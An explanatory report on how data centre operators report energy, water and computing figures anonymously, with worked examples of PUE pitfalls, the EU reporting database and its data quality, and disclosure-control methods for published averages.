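# Anonymised reporting of data centre power and compute use, and how regulators can check policy with it

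## What data centres can report and what regulators want to know

A data centre is a building, or part of one, that houses computer servers and the storage, network equipment, cooling and backup power they need. Some companies fill a data centre with their own machines. Others rent space in a colocation data centre, where the operator supplies power and cooling and customers run their own equipment. Cloud companies rent out computing, so their customers don't handle the servers.

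Governments have begun to regulate how much electricity and water data centres use, which requires figures that many operators treat as commercial secrets. One way to handle this conflict is anonymised reporting, in which operators submit figures without names, or someone combines the figures before anyone else can read them. Whether a regulator can still check a policy with anonymised figures depends on what it wants to find out.

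The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises governments on energy, estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, up 17% in a year. That was about 1.7% of the 28,600 TWh consumed worldwide, a total given in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). The IEA first projected that data centres would use 950 TWh in 2030. In November 2026 it projected roughly 1,000 TWh under its Stated Policies Scenario, which assumes the policies that governments have already adopted or announced, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

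Such totals are estimates, not sums of meter readings from every site. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, gives the newest official figure for the United States, 192 TWh in 2024 or 4.7% of the country's electricity. The researchers calculated it from shipments of computing equipment, assumptions about how much power each device draws, and simulations of cooling systems. The Energy Institute, a professional body that publishes a yearly statistical review, has a much higher US figure of nearly 313 TWh for 2025, which McCarthy (2026) reported for the news site Canary Media. A year's growth would explain only part of the gap, since the Berkeley forecast rises by about 25% a year, which would take 192 TWh to about 240 TWh. The two bodies may be counting different things as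 data centres. But the Energy Institute also puts the US share of world data centre demand at nearly 40%, which implies a world total close to 800 TWh, compared with the IEA's 485 TWh for the same year.

### From the grid connection to the chip

Readings from the sites would settle much of this. Power enters a large site at its grid connection, where the grid company's meter records it, and transformers then lower the voltage. From there, one branch feeds the chillers, pumps and fans that carry heat away, along with lighting and security systems. The other runs through an uninterruptible power supply, a set of batteries and electronics that provides power during a cut until the backup generators start. It then passes through distribution units to the metal racks that hold the servers. Every conversion along the way turns some electricity into heat, which the cooling plant must also remove.

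Total energy is everything the site uses over a period, usually a year. IT energy is the electricity used by servers, storage and network equipment, excluding cooling and power losses. The usual measure of efficiency, power usage effectiveness (PUE), divides one by the other:

PUE = total energy ÷ IT energy

A site with no overhead would have a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.0. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress, gives the example of a small data centre inside an office building. Computing uses half the power, and cooling and power supply use the other half, so the PUE is 2. Maksimov's *Information Is Power*, a policy paper that argues for mandatory reporting, puts IT equipment's share of a site's energy at 60 to 95%, which corresponds to a PUE between 1.67 and 1.05.

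Both figures in the PUE ratio depend on where the meter sits. The grid company's meter misses power generated on site, known as behind-the-meter generation. This matters more each year, as the IEA thinks that 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas plant may be powering data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. If the data centre is in a shared building, the grid meter also counts power used by the offices there. An operator can measure IT energy where power leaves the uninterruptible power supply (UPS) or further along, at the racks. Suppose a site uses 13 gigawatt-hours (GWh) in a year, of which 10.5 leave the UPS and 10 reach the racks. Its PUE is 1.24 by the first reading and 1.30 by the second. If a rule limits PUE without specifying the metering point, the operator can choose the one that gives the lower figure.

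Energy is also easy to confuse with capacity. Grid interconnection capacity is the most power a site may ask for at its connection, which Smith and colleagues define to include cooling and a design margin as well as computing. Installed IT power is the sum of the maximum power the manufacturers specify for each piece of computing equipment on the site. Actual draw is usually lower than either. Operators fill their buildings gradually and often ask for too large a connection at the start, which is why the IEA calls their real peak load uncertain. If a site has a connection of 100 megawatts (MW) but draws 35 MW on average, multiplying the connection by the hours in a year gives 876 GWh, nearly three times what the site used.

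Most of the gap between rated and actual power is due to utilisation, the average computing work a server does as a percentage of its maximum. Software on the server can measure utilisation, but an electricity meter cannot, because an idle server still draws power. Smith and colleagues assume that an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power, and that servers answering users' requests will run at 20% utilisation in 2030. When they raise both to 30%, their estimate of US consumption in 2030 rises from 649 to 782 TWh. Few unknowns in their model affect the estimate as much, and operators have the real values on their own systems.

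AI computing can also be measured in accelerator-hours. An accelerator is a chip, such as a GPU, built for the calculations that AI requires, and an accelerator-hour is one accelerator in use for one hour. A thousand accelerators running for a day make 24,000 accelerator-hours. Cloud companies often bill by the accelerator-hour, though a customer can pay for an hour in which the chip did very little. Converting power or accelerator-hours into an amount of computation requires further assumptions.

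| Measure | How to calculate it | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy | Grid supply plus on-site generation, minus any power sent out | Grid company (grid supply only); building operator |
| IT energy | Sum of the meters at the uninterruptible supply or the racks | Building operator |
| PUE | Total energy ÷ IT energy | Building operator |
| Water usage effectiveness | Litres of water used on site ÷ IT energy in kilowatt-hours | Building operator |
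| Installed IT power | Sum of the equipment's rated power | Owner of the equipment: in colocation, the tenant |
| Utilisation | Average computing work ÷ maximum possible | Whoever runs the servers: tenant or cloud company |
| Accelerator-hours | Number of accelerators × hours in use | Cloud company; the customer, for its own jobs |

In a colocation building, no single company can fill in the whole table. The building operator can read how many kilowatt-hours a bank's racks used, but cannot know how busy the bank's servers were and may not know which models they are. A law that requires only the building operator to report will therefore produce good data on energy but poor data on computing.

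A yearly total also doesn't show when a data centre used its electricity. To see that, a regulator needs interval data, which are meter readings taken every few minutes or every hour. Even these readings miss some of the rapid swings that worry grid engineers. According to the IEA, the server load in an AI data centre can swing by more than half of its rated capacity within a second.

### Where PUE misleads

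PUE is easy to calculate and most sites already track it, so it is the obvious candidate for a legal limit. It works well when the IT load stays the same. For example, a site with 10 GWh of IT energy and a PUE of 1.6 uses 16 GWh in total. If better cooling lowers the PUE to 1.2, the total falls to 12 GWh, a saving of 25%.

A site's PUE can rise when it saves electricity. A site that uses 10 GWh for IT and 3 GWh for overhead has a PUE of 1.30. If the operator switches off idle servers, IT energy might drop to 8 GWh and overhead to 2.8 GWh. Total use would fall by 17%, from 13 GWh to 10.8 GWh, but PUE would rise to 1.35. The site would then exceed a legal PUE limit of 1.30, which it met before the servers were switched off.

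The cause is that part of the overhead does not shrink with the computing. Pumps, lights and transformers use some power however few servers are on. The two readings fit a site with a fixed overhead of 2 GWh a year plus a tenth of a GWh for each GWh of IT energy, so that

PUE = 1 + 0.1 + (2 ÷ IT energy in GWh)

With this formula, the ratio improves whenever the IT load grows. If the operator doubled the load from 10 to 20 GWh, the PUE would fall to 1.20 while total consumption rose from 13 to 24 GWh. The energy used by real cooling plant does not rise in a straight line with load, but the PUE still falls as load grows at any site with a large fixed overhead.

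As Maksimov points out, PUE also covers only the efficiency of cooling and power supply, not that of the computing equipment. Two alternatives, IT usage effectiveness and IT work capacity, are meant to measure the equipment's efficiency, but few companies have adopted them and neither yet accounts for GPUs. PUE omits water use too. Evaporative cooling can lower a site's electricity use, and with it the PUE, but it uses more water. Nana Tchakoute and Tadonki (2026), in *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026*, still call PUE the standard measure for a single facility but no longer think it sufficient alone. They report that in dry regions litres per kilowatt-hour now take priority over it.

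A metric has to match the aim of the policy. PUE is enough to check a rule about wasteful cooling. The regulator needs total energy use if the aim is to hold down national consumption, and the megawatts drawn during hours of strain if the aim is to protect a local grid. Water usage effectiveness is the wrong metric for a town short of water, because a site can use fewer litres per kilowatt-hour and still use more water in total as it grows.

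### Why operators keep the figures back, and who wants them

Few companies publish any of this site by site. Maksimov cites a 2024 review by Eric Masanet and colleagues of thirteen major AI data centre operators. Only Google had published the electricity use of its AI hardware, and only Meta and Apple regularly reported data centres separately from the rest of the business. A company-wide total from Amazon, for example, could include electricity used by its grocery stores.

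Operators' reasons for withholding data are largely commercial. If one bank rents a whole hall in a colocation building, the hall's meter reading shows the bank's consumption, and the lease may forbid the landlord to disclose it. Electricity is a large running cost, so a rival who knew a site's consumption and PUE could estimate what it costs the operator to serve a customer, and underbid. A request for a bigger grid connection reveals an expansion plan, perhaps before the company has bought the land. Security is also a real concern, because attackers have targeted data centres in conflict zones, according to the IEA.

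These reasons justify withholding some figures more than others. The IEA uses satellites to track the construction of AI data centres, so the existence and rough size of a large site are hardly secret, and last year's water total would not help a saboteur much. An hourly load curve is more sensitive, since a competitor might use it to work out when a big training run began.

The people who would use the data want different things from it. Residents near a site care about their own bills and water, with some reason. The IEA warns that prices could rise in places where the power system invests for data centre demand that turns out differently, and the Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that a 100 MW site in the United States directly consumes about as much water as 2,600 households. A national average does not help these residents. Grid planners also need data on identifiable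 sites. Maksimov describes an incident in Virginia in which voltage fluctuations made 60 data centres disconnect from the grid and switch to their own generators, and operators had to scale back power plants quickly to avoid wider outages. To prepare for another such incident, planners need to know where those loads are on the network. Researchers mostly do not need to identify sites. Someone trying to narrow the Berkeley range for 2030, which runs from 521 to 843 TWh, would want measured idle power and utilisation from many sites but would not need their names.

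### Enforcement, evaluation and identity

A regulator can use the same readings for enforcement, which means deciding whether one named operator has met its duty, and for evaluation, which means deciding whether an infrastructure intervention changed outcomes across a group of sites. An infrastructure intervention is any rule, tariff, subsidy or technical change meant to alter how data centres use power, water, heat or the grid.

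In September 2026 the European Commission proposed a common rating scheme for data centres. It plans to propose minimum performance standards in the second quarter of 2027, according to its *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). If a standard capped power usage effectiveness (PUE) at, hypothetically, 1.3, then to enforce it an inspector would need a site's name, its readings and some proof of where the meters sat. Averages would not be enough, because they can hide a site that exceeds the cap. If four sites had a PUE of 1.2 and a fifth had a PUE of 1.6, all with equal IT loads, their average would be 1.28.

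Evaluating the same cap takes more data but doesn't require site names. The regulator has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the cap (the counterfactual), and a national average is a poor guide to that. If five new sites with a PUE of 1.2 join ten old sites with a PUE of 1.5, and each site uses 10 GWh of IT energy, the national figure falls from 1.5 to 1.4 although no old site has changed anything. The new sites might have been just as efficient without the cap. To see that the old sites haven't changed, an analyst has to follow them from year to year. A stable pseudonym, a code that replaces a site's name and stays the same over time, is enough for this. The analyst would also want each site's size, age and climate, but in a small country those details may point to one building.

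It therefore matters who can link a figure to a site. In confidential reporting, the regulator knows which site a figure belongs to but the public does not. In anonymised reporting, identifying details are removed or figures are merged before they reach the recipient, who then cannot link them to a site. The same readings can go first to a ministry under the operator's name and then to the public as a national total. An operator that trusts the ministry may accept being named to it and care only about anonymity in what is published. One that fears leaks, or does not want the state to know its plans either, will ask for anonymity from the start, and then the ministry cannot send an inspector to the site with the worst figure.

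Reported data can therefore identify a data centre to different degrees: by a public name, a name that only the regulator knows, a stable pseudonym, a code that changes every year, or only as part of a group total. The question is how much identifying detail a regulator can remove and still check each type of policy, whether a limit on PUE, a grid connection rule or a duty to cut demand.

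## The EU database: what operators report and how reliable it is

Data centre operators in the European Union report site by site, under their own names, to a database that shows the public only totals and averages. Article 12 of the Energy Efficiency Directive, a 2023 law that sets energy-saving duties for member states, requires the European Commission to run this database. It also requires member states to make owners and operators publish certain facts about each data centre, including its energy and water use, unless trade secret or confidentiality law protects that information. The Green Web Foundation's *What we've learned about the sustainability of datacentres in Europe* explains that an operator can therefore keep a figure off its website as a trade secret but must still submit it to the database.

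*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out what operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of installed IT power must report. The first reports were due on 15 September 2024. Since 2025 the deadline has been 15 May each year, for figures from the previous calendar year. A company with several sites files a separate report for each. Operators report through their member state's scheme if it has one, as Germany does, and otherwise enter the data directly in the European database.

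Each report gives the site's name, owner, operator, municipality, type and opening date. A member state can see every figure from its own territory, and the Commission can see those from all member states. Both must keep individual sites' figures confidential, so the public sees only anonymised data.

### What operators measure, and where

| Group | What operators report | Where the figure comes from |
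|---|---|---|
| Energy | Total energy, IT energy, energy from backup generators | Meters at each supply entering the site; meters at each uninterruptible power supply (UPS) |
| Water | All water, and drinking water separately | Meters where water enters the site |
| Heat and cooling | Heat reused elsewhere, waste heat temperature, air temperature setting for the servers, refrigerants, warmth of the local climate | Hand-over point to the heat user; heat exchangers at the edge of the computer room; cooling controls; equipment records; public weather data |
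| Renewables | Energy from certificates, power contracts and on-site generation | Purchase records, contracts, on-site meters |
| Grid services | Whether the site helps to stabilise the grid, and the battery capacity it offers | Contracts and market records |
| Server and storage capacity | Servers' summed performance ratings; petabytes of storage | Manufacturers' data for the equipment in place on 31 December |
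| Data traffic | Available bandwidth; data sent and received over the year | The operator, its customers or telecom companies |

The energy total includes behind-the-meter generation and fuel burned for cooling. The regulation specifies the UPS as the normal metering point for IT energy. A site without a UPS can measure at its power distribution units or at another point the operator names.

A July 2026 draft of amended rules would require operators to measure IT energy at the racks instead of at the UPS, according to *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) by the law firm Linklaters. Electricity lost between the UPS and the racks would then count as overhead, which would raise the PUE of the site described earlier from 1.24 to 1.30. Linklaters expects the change to improve PUE values, but this calculation shows they would get worse. Someone comparing averages from before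 and after the change might wrongly conclude that Europe's data centres had become less efficient, so analysts need to know where each site measured its IT energy in each year.

Installed IT power has a similar problem. An operator that cannot determine its installed IT power may instead report the largest IT load that the building's power and cooling systems can support. The operator has to say which figure it used, but a national total would still mix installed equipment with building capacity.

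The renewables figures mostly describe purchases. A guarantee of origin is a certificate that someone generated a given amount of renewable power, and a data centre can buy it separately from its electricity. The consultancy EY and the research institutes AIT and Borderstep analysed the first round of reports for the Commission. Their *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (July 2025) found that renewables covered 87% of reported consumption, against about 45% of electricity use across the EU. But 70% of that renewable energy came from certificates, 29% from power purchase agreements and only 0.2% from generation on site.

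Other parts of the report leave out what a regulator would most like to know. Operators state whether a site provides grid services such as shifting its peak demand, but they send no interval data, so nobody can use the database to check that the site cut its load on a particular afternoon. Server capacity is a sum of benchmark ratings, so a server that sits idle all year adds as much to the total as a busy one. Operators only have to count servers installed after the regulation took effect in June 2024, so the totals will understate the capacity of older sites for years.

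### Figures that only the tenants have

Colocation data centres made up 54% of the sites in the first reporting round. Their operators found server and storage capacity hardest to report, because the equipment and the data about it belong to the tenants. Some operators had no figures for the whole building because so many companies ran equipment there.

Article 3 of the European Commission's regulation allows a colocation operator to collect its customers' figures "if necessary, by setting up an anonymous internal reporting mechanism". The regulation doesn't specify how such a mechanism should work. In a simple version, each tenant would fill in a form without giving its name, and the operator would add up the figures and submit the total for the building.

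Tenants have good reason to want anonymity. A list of a company's servers shows roughly what it is doing and how fast it is growing, and some colocation operators also sell hosting services that compete with their tenants. Anonymous forms let a tenant contribute to the total without giving the operator an inventory under its own name. The ministry loses no detail, since it only receives the building's total anyway. But the protection is weak in a building with few tenants, because the operator knows how much power each one draws and can easily guess who sent in the longest list of servers.

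When tenants report anonymously, the operator cannot trace errors. Suppose ten tenants have 5 petabytes of storage each, 50 in total. If one of them enters its figure in terabytes, as 5,000, the total comes to 5,045. The operator will see that something is wrong but won't know whom to ask. If a tenant instead forgets half its storage, the total drops to 47.5 and probably nobody notices. With names on the forms, the operator could compare each tenant's declared equipment with the power its racks draw, and would notice if a tenant had left out half its servers.

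If only nine of ten tenants return their forms, the operator also can't tell whose is missing or how much equipment it would have listed. The regulation lets colocation operators extrapolate from equipment that accounts for at least 90% of the installed IT power of their new servers. To show that it has reached 90%, the operator would need each anonymous form to state the equipment's rated power as well. One remedy would be to give each tenant a code that only an outside accountant can match to the tenant's name. The operator could then send back a query without learning who answered it.

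Nobody has yet shown how accurate the tenants' figures are. The study team left server capacity, storage and data traffic out of its tests, but warned that the server measure may be too vague and may not capture the performance of GPU servers, which matter most for AI.

### Testing the first round

The team members signed a confidentiality declaration, and the Commission gave them anonymised data that included each site's country, type and opening year, but no names or municipalities. They first tested completeness, meaning how many sites had reported and which fields those sites had filled in.

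By June 2025, 770 data centres had submitted figures for 2023. The team estimated that the EU has 2,199 data centres, which would mean that 35% reported. It based the estimate mainly on Data Center Map, a commercial directory that operators join voluntarily, and on information from national associations. The assessment's conclusion describes the 35% as a share of "eligible" sites, which is misleading because the 2,199 may include sites too small to have to report. Only 608 of the 770 were known to be above the 500 kW reporting threshold. The team found no source for the total number of sites above the threshold, so the share of operators that obeyed the law is unknown.

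Coverage varied widely between countries. Germany, whose national law also covers smaller sites, supplied 335 reports, 44% of the total. Ireland supplied 18 from an estimated 123 sites, and Sweden 7 from 103. Cyprus, Czechia, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia supplied no figures, and Estonia sent ranges that the team couldn't use.

On average across countries, 97% of reporting sites gave usable entries for total energy and 96% for IT energy. Entries were least often usable for waste heat temperature (73%), backup generator energy (78%), the measure of local warmth (82%) and power purchase agreements (84%). These averages give Malta's single site as much weight as Germany's 335 together, and they leave out the Netherlands. If every site in the other countries counts equally, the figure for waste heat temperature rises to about 81%, because every German site filled in that field but only half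 the French ones did.

To test data quality, the team first looked for contradictions within each report. For example, a site's IT energy cannot exceed its total energy, and its drinking water use cannot exceed its total water use. More than 95% of entries passed each of these checks. But an operator that overstated both energy figures tenfold would still pass, and its PUE would look normal.

The team then calculated four measures for each site and checked whether they fell within a plausible range.

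| Measure | Share judged reliable | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Full-load hours | 68.7% | Below 50 or above 8,760 hours a year |
| PUE | 86.1% | Missing or unrealistically high |
| Power density | 88.4% | Zero or far too few kilowatts per square metre |
| Water usage effectiveness | 93.5% | Missing or unrealistically high |

Full-load hours are a year's energy divided by installed power. A site with 1 MW of equipment that uses 4,380 MWh in a year has run for the equivalent of 4,380 hours at full power, or half the year. A value above 8,760, the number of hours in a year, usually means the operator reported the wrong energy, power or units.

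The team judged 76.8% of sites reliable overall, which it rounds up to "around 80%" in the conclusion. Even the lower figure is hard to interpret, because the team counted 151 sites as potentially unreliable but 183 failed the full-load test. A site could therefore be judged reliable without passing all four tests.

A few wrong entries can badly distort a total. The average installed IT power was 17,075 kW, but the median was 1,287 kW, and only 55 sites reported more than 10 MW. If the average were right, the average site's equipment would have run for about 900 full-load hours, or a tenth of the year. The medians suggest about 4,200 hours. The most likely explanation is that some operators used the wrong unit. Entering a single 1 MW site in watts instead of kilowatts would raise the average of 770 sites by about 1,300 kW.

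The team could explain some odd values from the anonymised data alone. For example, a new data centre may have a very high PUE because its cooling is already running while its halls are nearly empty, and the opening year can reveal this. The team could find other suspicious entries in the same data, but correcting them often required someone who knew the site to contact the operator.

### How missing sites bias an average

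Suppose a country has 20 data centres with equal IT loads. Ten have a PUE of 1.2 and ten a PUE of 1.6, so the true average is 1.40. In the first year, seven sites report, about the same share as in the EU's first round. If six are efficient and one is inefficient, the published average is 1.26. The next year, five more inefficient sites report and the average rises to 1.40. No site's PUE has changed, but a minister might conclude from the published averages that the country's efficiency policy had failed.

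The size of the error depends on how many sites are missing and how much they differ from the others:

reported average − true average = share missing × (average of reporting sites − average of missing sites)

In the first year of the example, 65% of sites do not report, and their average PUE is 0.22 higher than that of the sites that do. The published average is therefore about 0.14 too low. More reports will not necessarily reduce the error if they all come from the same kind of site.

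The first round contains a likely case of this bias. PUE generally improved with size, from 1.64 for sites of 500 to 1,000 kW to 1.21 for those above 10 MW. But sites below 500 kW averaged 1.63, when the trend would suggest a figure above 1.64. The assessment's explanation is that many of these small sites reported voluntarily, and volunteers tend to be more ambitious about efficiency.

For the EU as a whole, even the direction of the bias is uncertain. The true PUE is better than the reported one if the missing sites are mostly large and new, and worse if they are mostly small and old. An analyst could correct for this by giving more weight to under-represented types of site, but would need to know how many sites of each size and type exist, and no member state could provide a full count. A ministry could build a list from grid connections and building permits, then compare it with the reports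 to see which sites are missing. This works only if the reports include names, or codes the ministry can match to its list.

The treatment of zeros also affects the results. The team calculated water usage effectiveness from only 458 sites, leaving out those that reported zero water use. Some of those operators may have skipped the question, but others may have cooling systems that need almost no water, and excluding these would overstate the sector's water use. Only 67 sites reported reusing waste heat. They reused 23.5% of their energy as heat, but the share across all reporting sites was 1.9%. Several countries with known heat reuse projects reported none, so the true share may be higher.

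### Who checks the figures

Operators measure and report their own figures, and in mid-2025 the Commission's software had no automatic checks. But some national portals rejected impossible entries, and experts reviewed the outliers. The study team recommended that the European portal warn operators as they type if a figure looks wrong.

Member states are responsible for verifying the reports, which could take time. Under the March 2026 draft of the rating rules, a site's public label can stay valid for longer if its member state has not finished verifying the report, according to the law firm Philip Lee. The regulation requires operators to keep a record of their measurement points and devices for at least ten years, but the clause does not mention the readings themselves. An inspector can use the record to establish whether an operator metered IT energy at the UPS or somewhere else, and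 so whether its PUE is comparable with other sites'.

The EU has put off deciding whether to require independent audits. The July draft of the rating rules requires the Commission to review them by the end of 2028 and to consider partial certification or auditing then, Linklaters notes. The Commission approved the rules in September 2026, after which the European Parliament and the Council had two months to scrutinise them, according to Telecompaper's *EU approves data centre energy labelling scheme*. The first labels are due by 15 August 2027, so the public will compare sites on unaudited figures for at least a year. The Commission is also consulting on minimum performance standards until 14 December 2026. If those standards rely on the same unaudited reports, a site could pass because its operator reported flattering figures.

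Operators have also complained about reporting. At a workshop in March 2025, 75% of the 71 people who answered a poll called it difficult or fairly difficult. Some wanted the Commission to drop figures that depend on customers' equipment, along with redundant traffic indicators. The study team agreed that traffic isn't needed to calculate any of the scheme's four ratios (PUE, water, heat reuse and renewables) and suggested that the Commission reconsider whether to require it. Removing it would make reporting easier and have little effect on checking a PUE limit, but it would also remove one of the few indications of how much work a data centre does.

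Another complaint is that the scheme treats different sites the same way. Peters (2026) made this objection for the technology trade association CCIA in *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities*, on the day the Commission adopted the rating rules. The objection has some merit, since a PUE of 1.1 or 1.2 is much easier to achieve in the Nordic countries than in Greece. An evaluator can adjust for climate, but local warmth was one of the fields that operators most often left blank or filled in wrongly.

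The law firm DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label* identifies confidentiality as the most serious difficulty. The Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) reports that worries about confidentiality still compromised the second round of reporting, which took place in 2025 and covered 2024, and that data quality remains a concern. The Netherlands was the first member state to publish its figures and did so more openly than any other, which exposed persistent errors. However, such openness may also make operators less willing to report.

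## How the EU publishes averages while hiding individual sites

Annex IV of the European Commission's 2024 regulation lists what the public may see of the EU database. For each member state, the Commission publishes the number of reporting data centres, the number in each size category, and total installed IT power, energy use and water use. It also publishes averages of the scheme's four ratios (PUE, water, heat reuse and renewables) for the whole country, for each size category and for each type of data centre. The types are enterprise, colocation and co-hosting, in which customers use the operator's own machines. The Commission publishes the same measures for the EU as a whole.

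The size categories start at 100 kW of installed IT power, and the top one, "very large", covers everything above 10 MW, so an 11 MW building is in the same category as a 200 MW campus.

Under a threshold rule, the Commission may publish a country's average for a type or size of data centre only if at least three data centres are in that category. The rule does not cover national totals or the average for the whole country. Malta had only one reporting site in the first round, so a literal reading of Annex IV would require the Commission to publish that site's power, energy, water use and PUE as Malta's. But Article 5(5) of the same regulation requires the Commission to keep individual sites' figures confidential, and the regulation doesn't specify which provision takes priority.

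### What the weighting does to an average

The Commission weights each site's ratio by the site's total energy. Suppose a country has three colocation data centres, just enough to pass the threshold:

| Site | Total energy (GWh) | PUE | IT energy (GWh) | Total energy × PUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 400 | 1.15 | 347.8 | 460 |
| Medium | 20 | 1.50 | 13.3 | 30 |
| Small | 15 | 1.60 | 9.4 | 24 |
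| Sum | 435 | | 370.5 | 514 |

The published average is 514 ÷ 435, or 1.18. A simple average of the three PUEs would be 1.42. Dividing the three sites' total energy by their total IT energy gives 1.17, which is the PUE they would have if they were one site.

The weighted average can never be lower than that combined figure, and the two are equal only if every site has the same PUE. The average is otherwise higher because an inefficient site's overhead raises both its PUE and its total energy, which is the weight. The gap is small here, but an analyst who compares the EU's averages with figures from a country that divides total energy by total IT energy should expect some difference from the calculation method alone. The heat reuse and renewable energy ratios don't have this problem, because total energy is already their denominator.

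For evaluating a policy, it matters more that the large site almost determines the average. If a PUE limit of 1.3 made the other two operators improve their cooling until they just complied, the published average would fall only from 1.18 to 1.16, even though two of the three sites had changed a great deal. A small improvement at the large site could produce the same drop with no change at the other two. Publishing the number of sites above 1.3 alongside the average would distinguish these two cases without naming any site.

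### Working out a hidden site's PUE

The average also reveals a good deal about the large site. Outsiders can often estimate how a group's energy is divided, for example from grid connections, building permits or company reports. If they know the shares in this example, they can rearrange the average:

large site's PUE = (435 × average − 20 × medium site's PUE − 15 × small site's PUE) ÷ 400

They don't know the other two PUEs, but they can assume both are between 1.1 and 2.0. Using these extremes and the average to three decimals (1.182), they find that the large site's PUE is between 1.11 and 1.19. Rounding the average to 1.18 widens the range by less than 0.01 at each end.

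A competitor inside the group can estimate the large site's PUE more precisely because it knows its own. For the operator of the 20 GWh site, the only other unknown is the 15 GWh site's PUE, so it can place the large site's between 1.14 and 1.17. If both smaller operators published their PUEs, anyone could calculate that the large site's is 1.15.

The method works much less well for the small site. If someone guesses a PUE of 1.1 to 1.2 for the large site and 1.1 to 2.0 for the medium one, the small site's PUE could be almost anything. The published average therefore mainly exposes the largest operators.

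### How statistics offices protect small groups

National statistics offices have the same problem when they publish the turnover of an industry with one big firm. Their methods for preventing readers from working out an individual's figure are called statistical disclosure control. The simplest is to require a minimum number of contributors. If there are only two, each can subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's exact figure. A third contributor means that each can learn only the sum of the other two, but as the example shows, one site can account for nearly all of that sum.

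A dominance rule deals with this by withholding a figure if one or a few contributors make up too much of it. An office might set the limit at 75% for the largest contributor. The large site uses 400 of 435 GWh, or 92%, so the office would withhold the figure even though three sites contribute.

Dominance rules miss some cases. If three sites use 50, 48 and 2 GWh, the largest has only half the total and passes a 75% limit. But the operator of the 48 GWh site can subtract its own use from 100 and get 52 GWh, which is within 4% of the largest site's true figure. The p% rule tests for this directly. It assumes that the second-largest contributor will try to estimate the largest, and withholds the total if the estimate would be too close:

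withhold if total − largest − second largest < p% of largest

The left side is the smaller contributors' combined total, which is also the error in the second-largest contributor's estimate. In the 435 GWh example, the error is 15 GWh, or 3.75% of 400 GWh. With p set at 10, the remaining sites would have to use at least 40 GWh between them before the office could publish the total. Offices often keep p secret because a reader who knows it can narrow down the withheld figures.

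Withholding one figure is not enough if readers can calculate it from the others. Suppose a country's overall PUE is 1.25. Its medium sites use 10% of the energy and average 1.60, and its large sites use 20% and average 1.40. The Commission withholds the average for the "very large" category because it contains only two sites. Anyone who knows the energy shares can still calculate it:

(1.25 − 0.1 × 1.60 − 0.2 × 1.40) ÷ 0.7 = 1.16

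Each of the two operators could then subtract its own site and learn the other's PUE. To prevent this, statistics offices also withhold a second figure that would have been safe to publish by itself, a practice called secondary suppression. If the average for large sites were withheld too, readers would know only that the PUE of the very large sites was between 1.00 and 1.24 (again assuming a PUE of 1.1 to 2.0 for the category they can't see). Annex IV has no provision for secondary suppression and always gives the overall average.

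Differencing applies the same trick to two versions of a figure, and it works even when the figure covers dozens of sites. Suppose the Commission publishes a country's total energy as 300 GWh with an average PUE of 1.40. One operator then reports late, and the Commission updates the figures to 350 GWh and 1.36. The late site must have used 50 GWh. Multiplying each total by its average gives 420 before the update and 476 after it, so the late site's PUE is 56 ÷ 50, or 1.12.

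Differencing is less exact between years because the existing sites' consumption also changes. But the number of reporting sites is public, so a reader can see when exactly one has joined, and local newspapers will usually have reported which. If the other sites are small or stable, most of the increase comes from the new site. An office can reduce the risk by fixing a publication date and not revising the figures afterwards, but this leaves known errors in place, which is a real drawback given how many the first round contained.

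Sites that report zero cause another problem. Suppose a country's data centres use 1,000 GWh and reuse 2% of it as heat, which is 20 GWh. If thirty sites reported but only one is connected to a district heating network, and local people know which one, they can tell that it supplied all 20 GWh. A sensible threshold rule would count only the sites that contribute to the figure, but Annex IV counts every site in the category.

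The Commission could fix most of this by adding a dominance or p% test and extending the rules to national figures, though it would lose some detail for small countries. It could also add random noise to the figures or have operators combine them in encrypted form, but Annex IV provides for neither. These methods would affect researchers, who have only the published figures, but not enforcement, because ministries see every site in their territory. Statistics offices often let approved researchers work on detailed records in a secure room and check the results before release. The EU regulation provides for the reuse of aggregated data in European statistics but sets up no such access to site data. The Commission's own study team analysed anonymised site records under a confidentiality declaration, so a similar arrangement is evidently possible.

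### The dispute over the confidentiality clause

The EU publishes only totals and averages, and Article 5(5) also declares every figure about an individual data centre to be confidential information that affects operators' commercial interests.

Schmidt and Joyner (2026) showed in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* that the clause came from industry. They were reporting for Investigate Europe, a team of journalists from several countries. The Commission's first draft, from December 2023, provided only for publishing aggregated data. In early 2024, Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, each proposed the same new article in comments on the draft. The Commission's final text of March 2024 included it almost word for word.

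The addition matters because of freedom of information law. Even if the database shows only averages, a resident can still ask a ministry for one site's water use, and the ministry would have to consider the request. Article 5(5) is meant to settle such requests in advance. It refers to the exceptions for commercial interests in two EU laws, one on access to the EU institutions' documents and one on access to environmental information held by national authorities. In early 2025, according to Schmidt and Joyner, a senior Commission official emailed national authorities to remind them that they had to keep each site's figures confidential.

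Ten legal scholars told the journalists that the clause could violate EU transparency rules, particularly the Aarhus Convention, an international treaty on access to environmental information that binds the EU. The convention allows authorities to protect commercial secrets, but they must interpret such exceptions narrowly and consider the public interest in disclosure. They can't use commercial secrecy to withhold information on emissions that matters for protecting the environment. Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam argued that authorities should decide case by case what deserves protection. Luc Lavrysen, a former president of the Belgian Constitutional Court, considered the blanket clause a clear violation. Jerzy Jendrośka, who spent 19 years on the body that oversees the convention, could not recall a comparable case in two decades.

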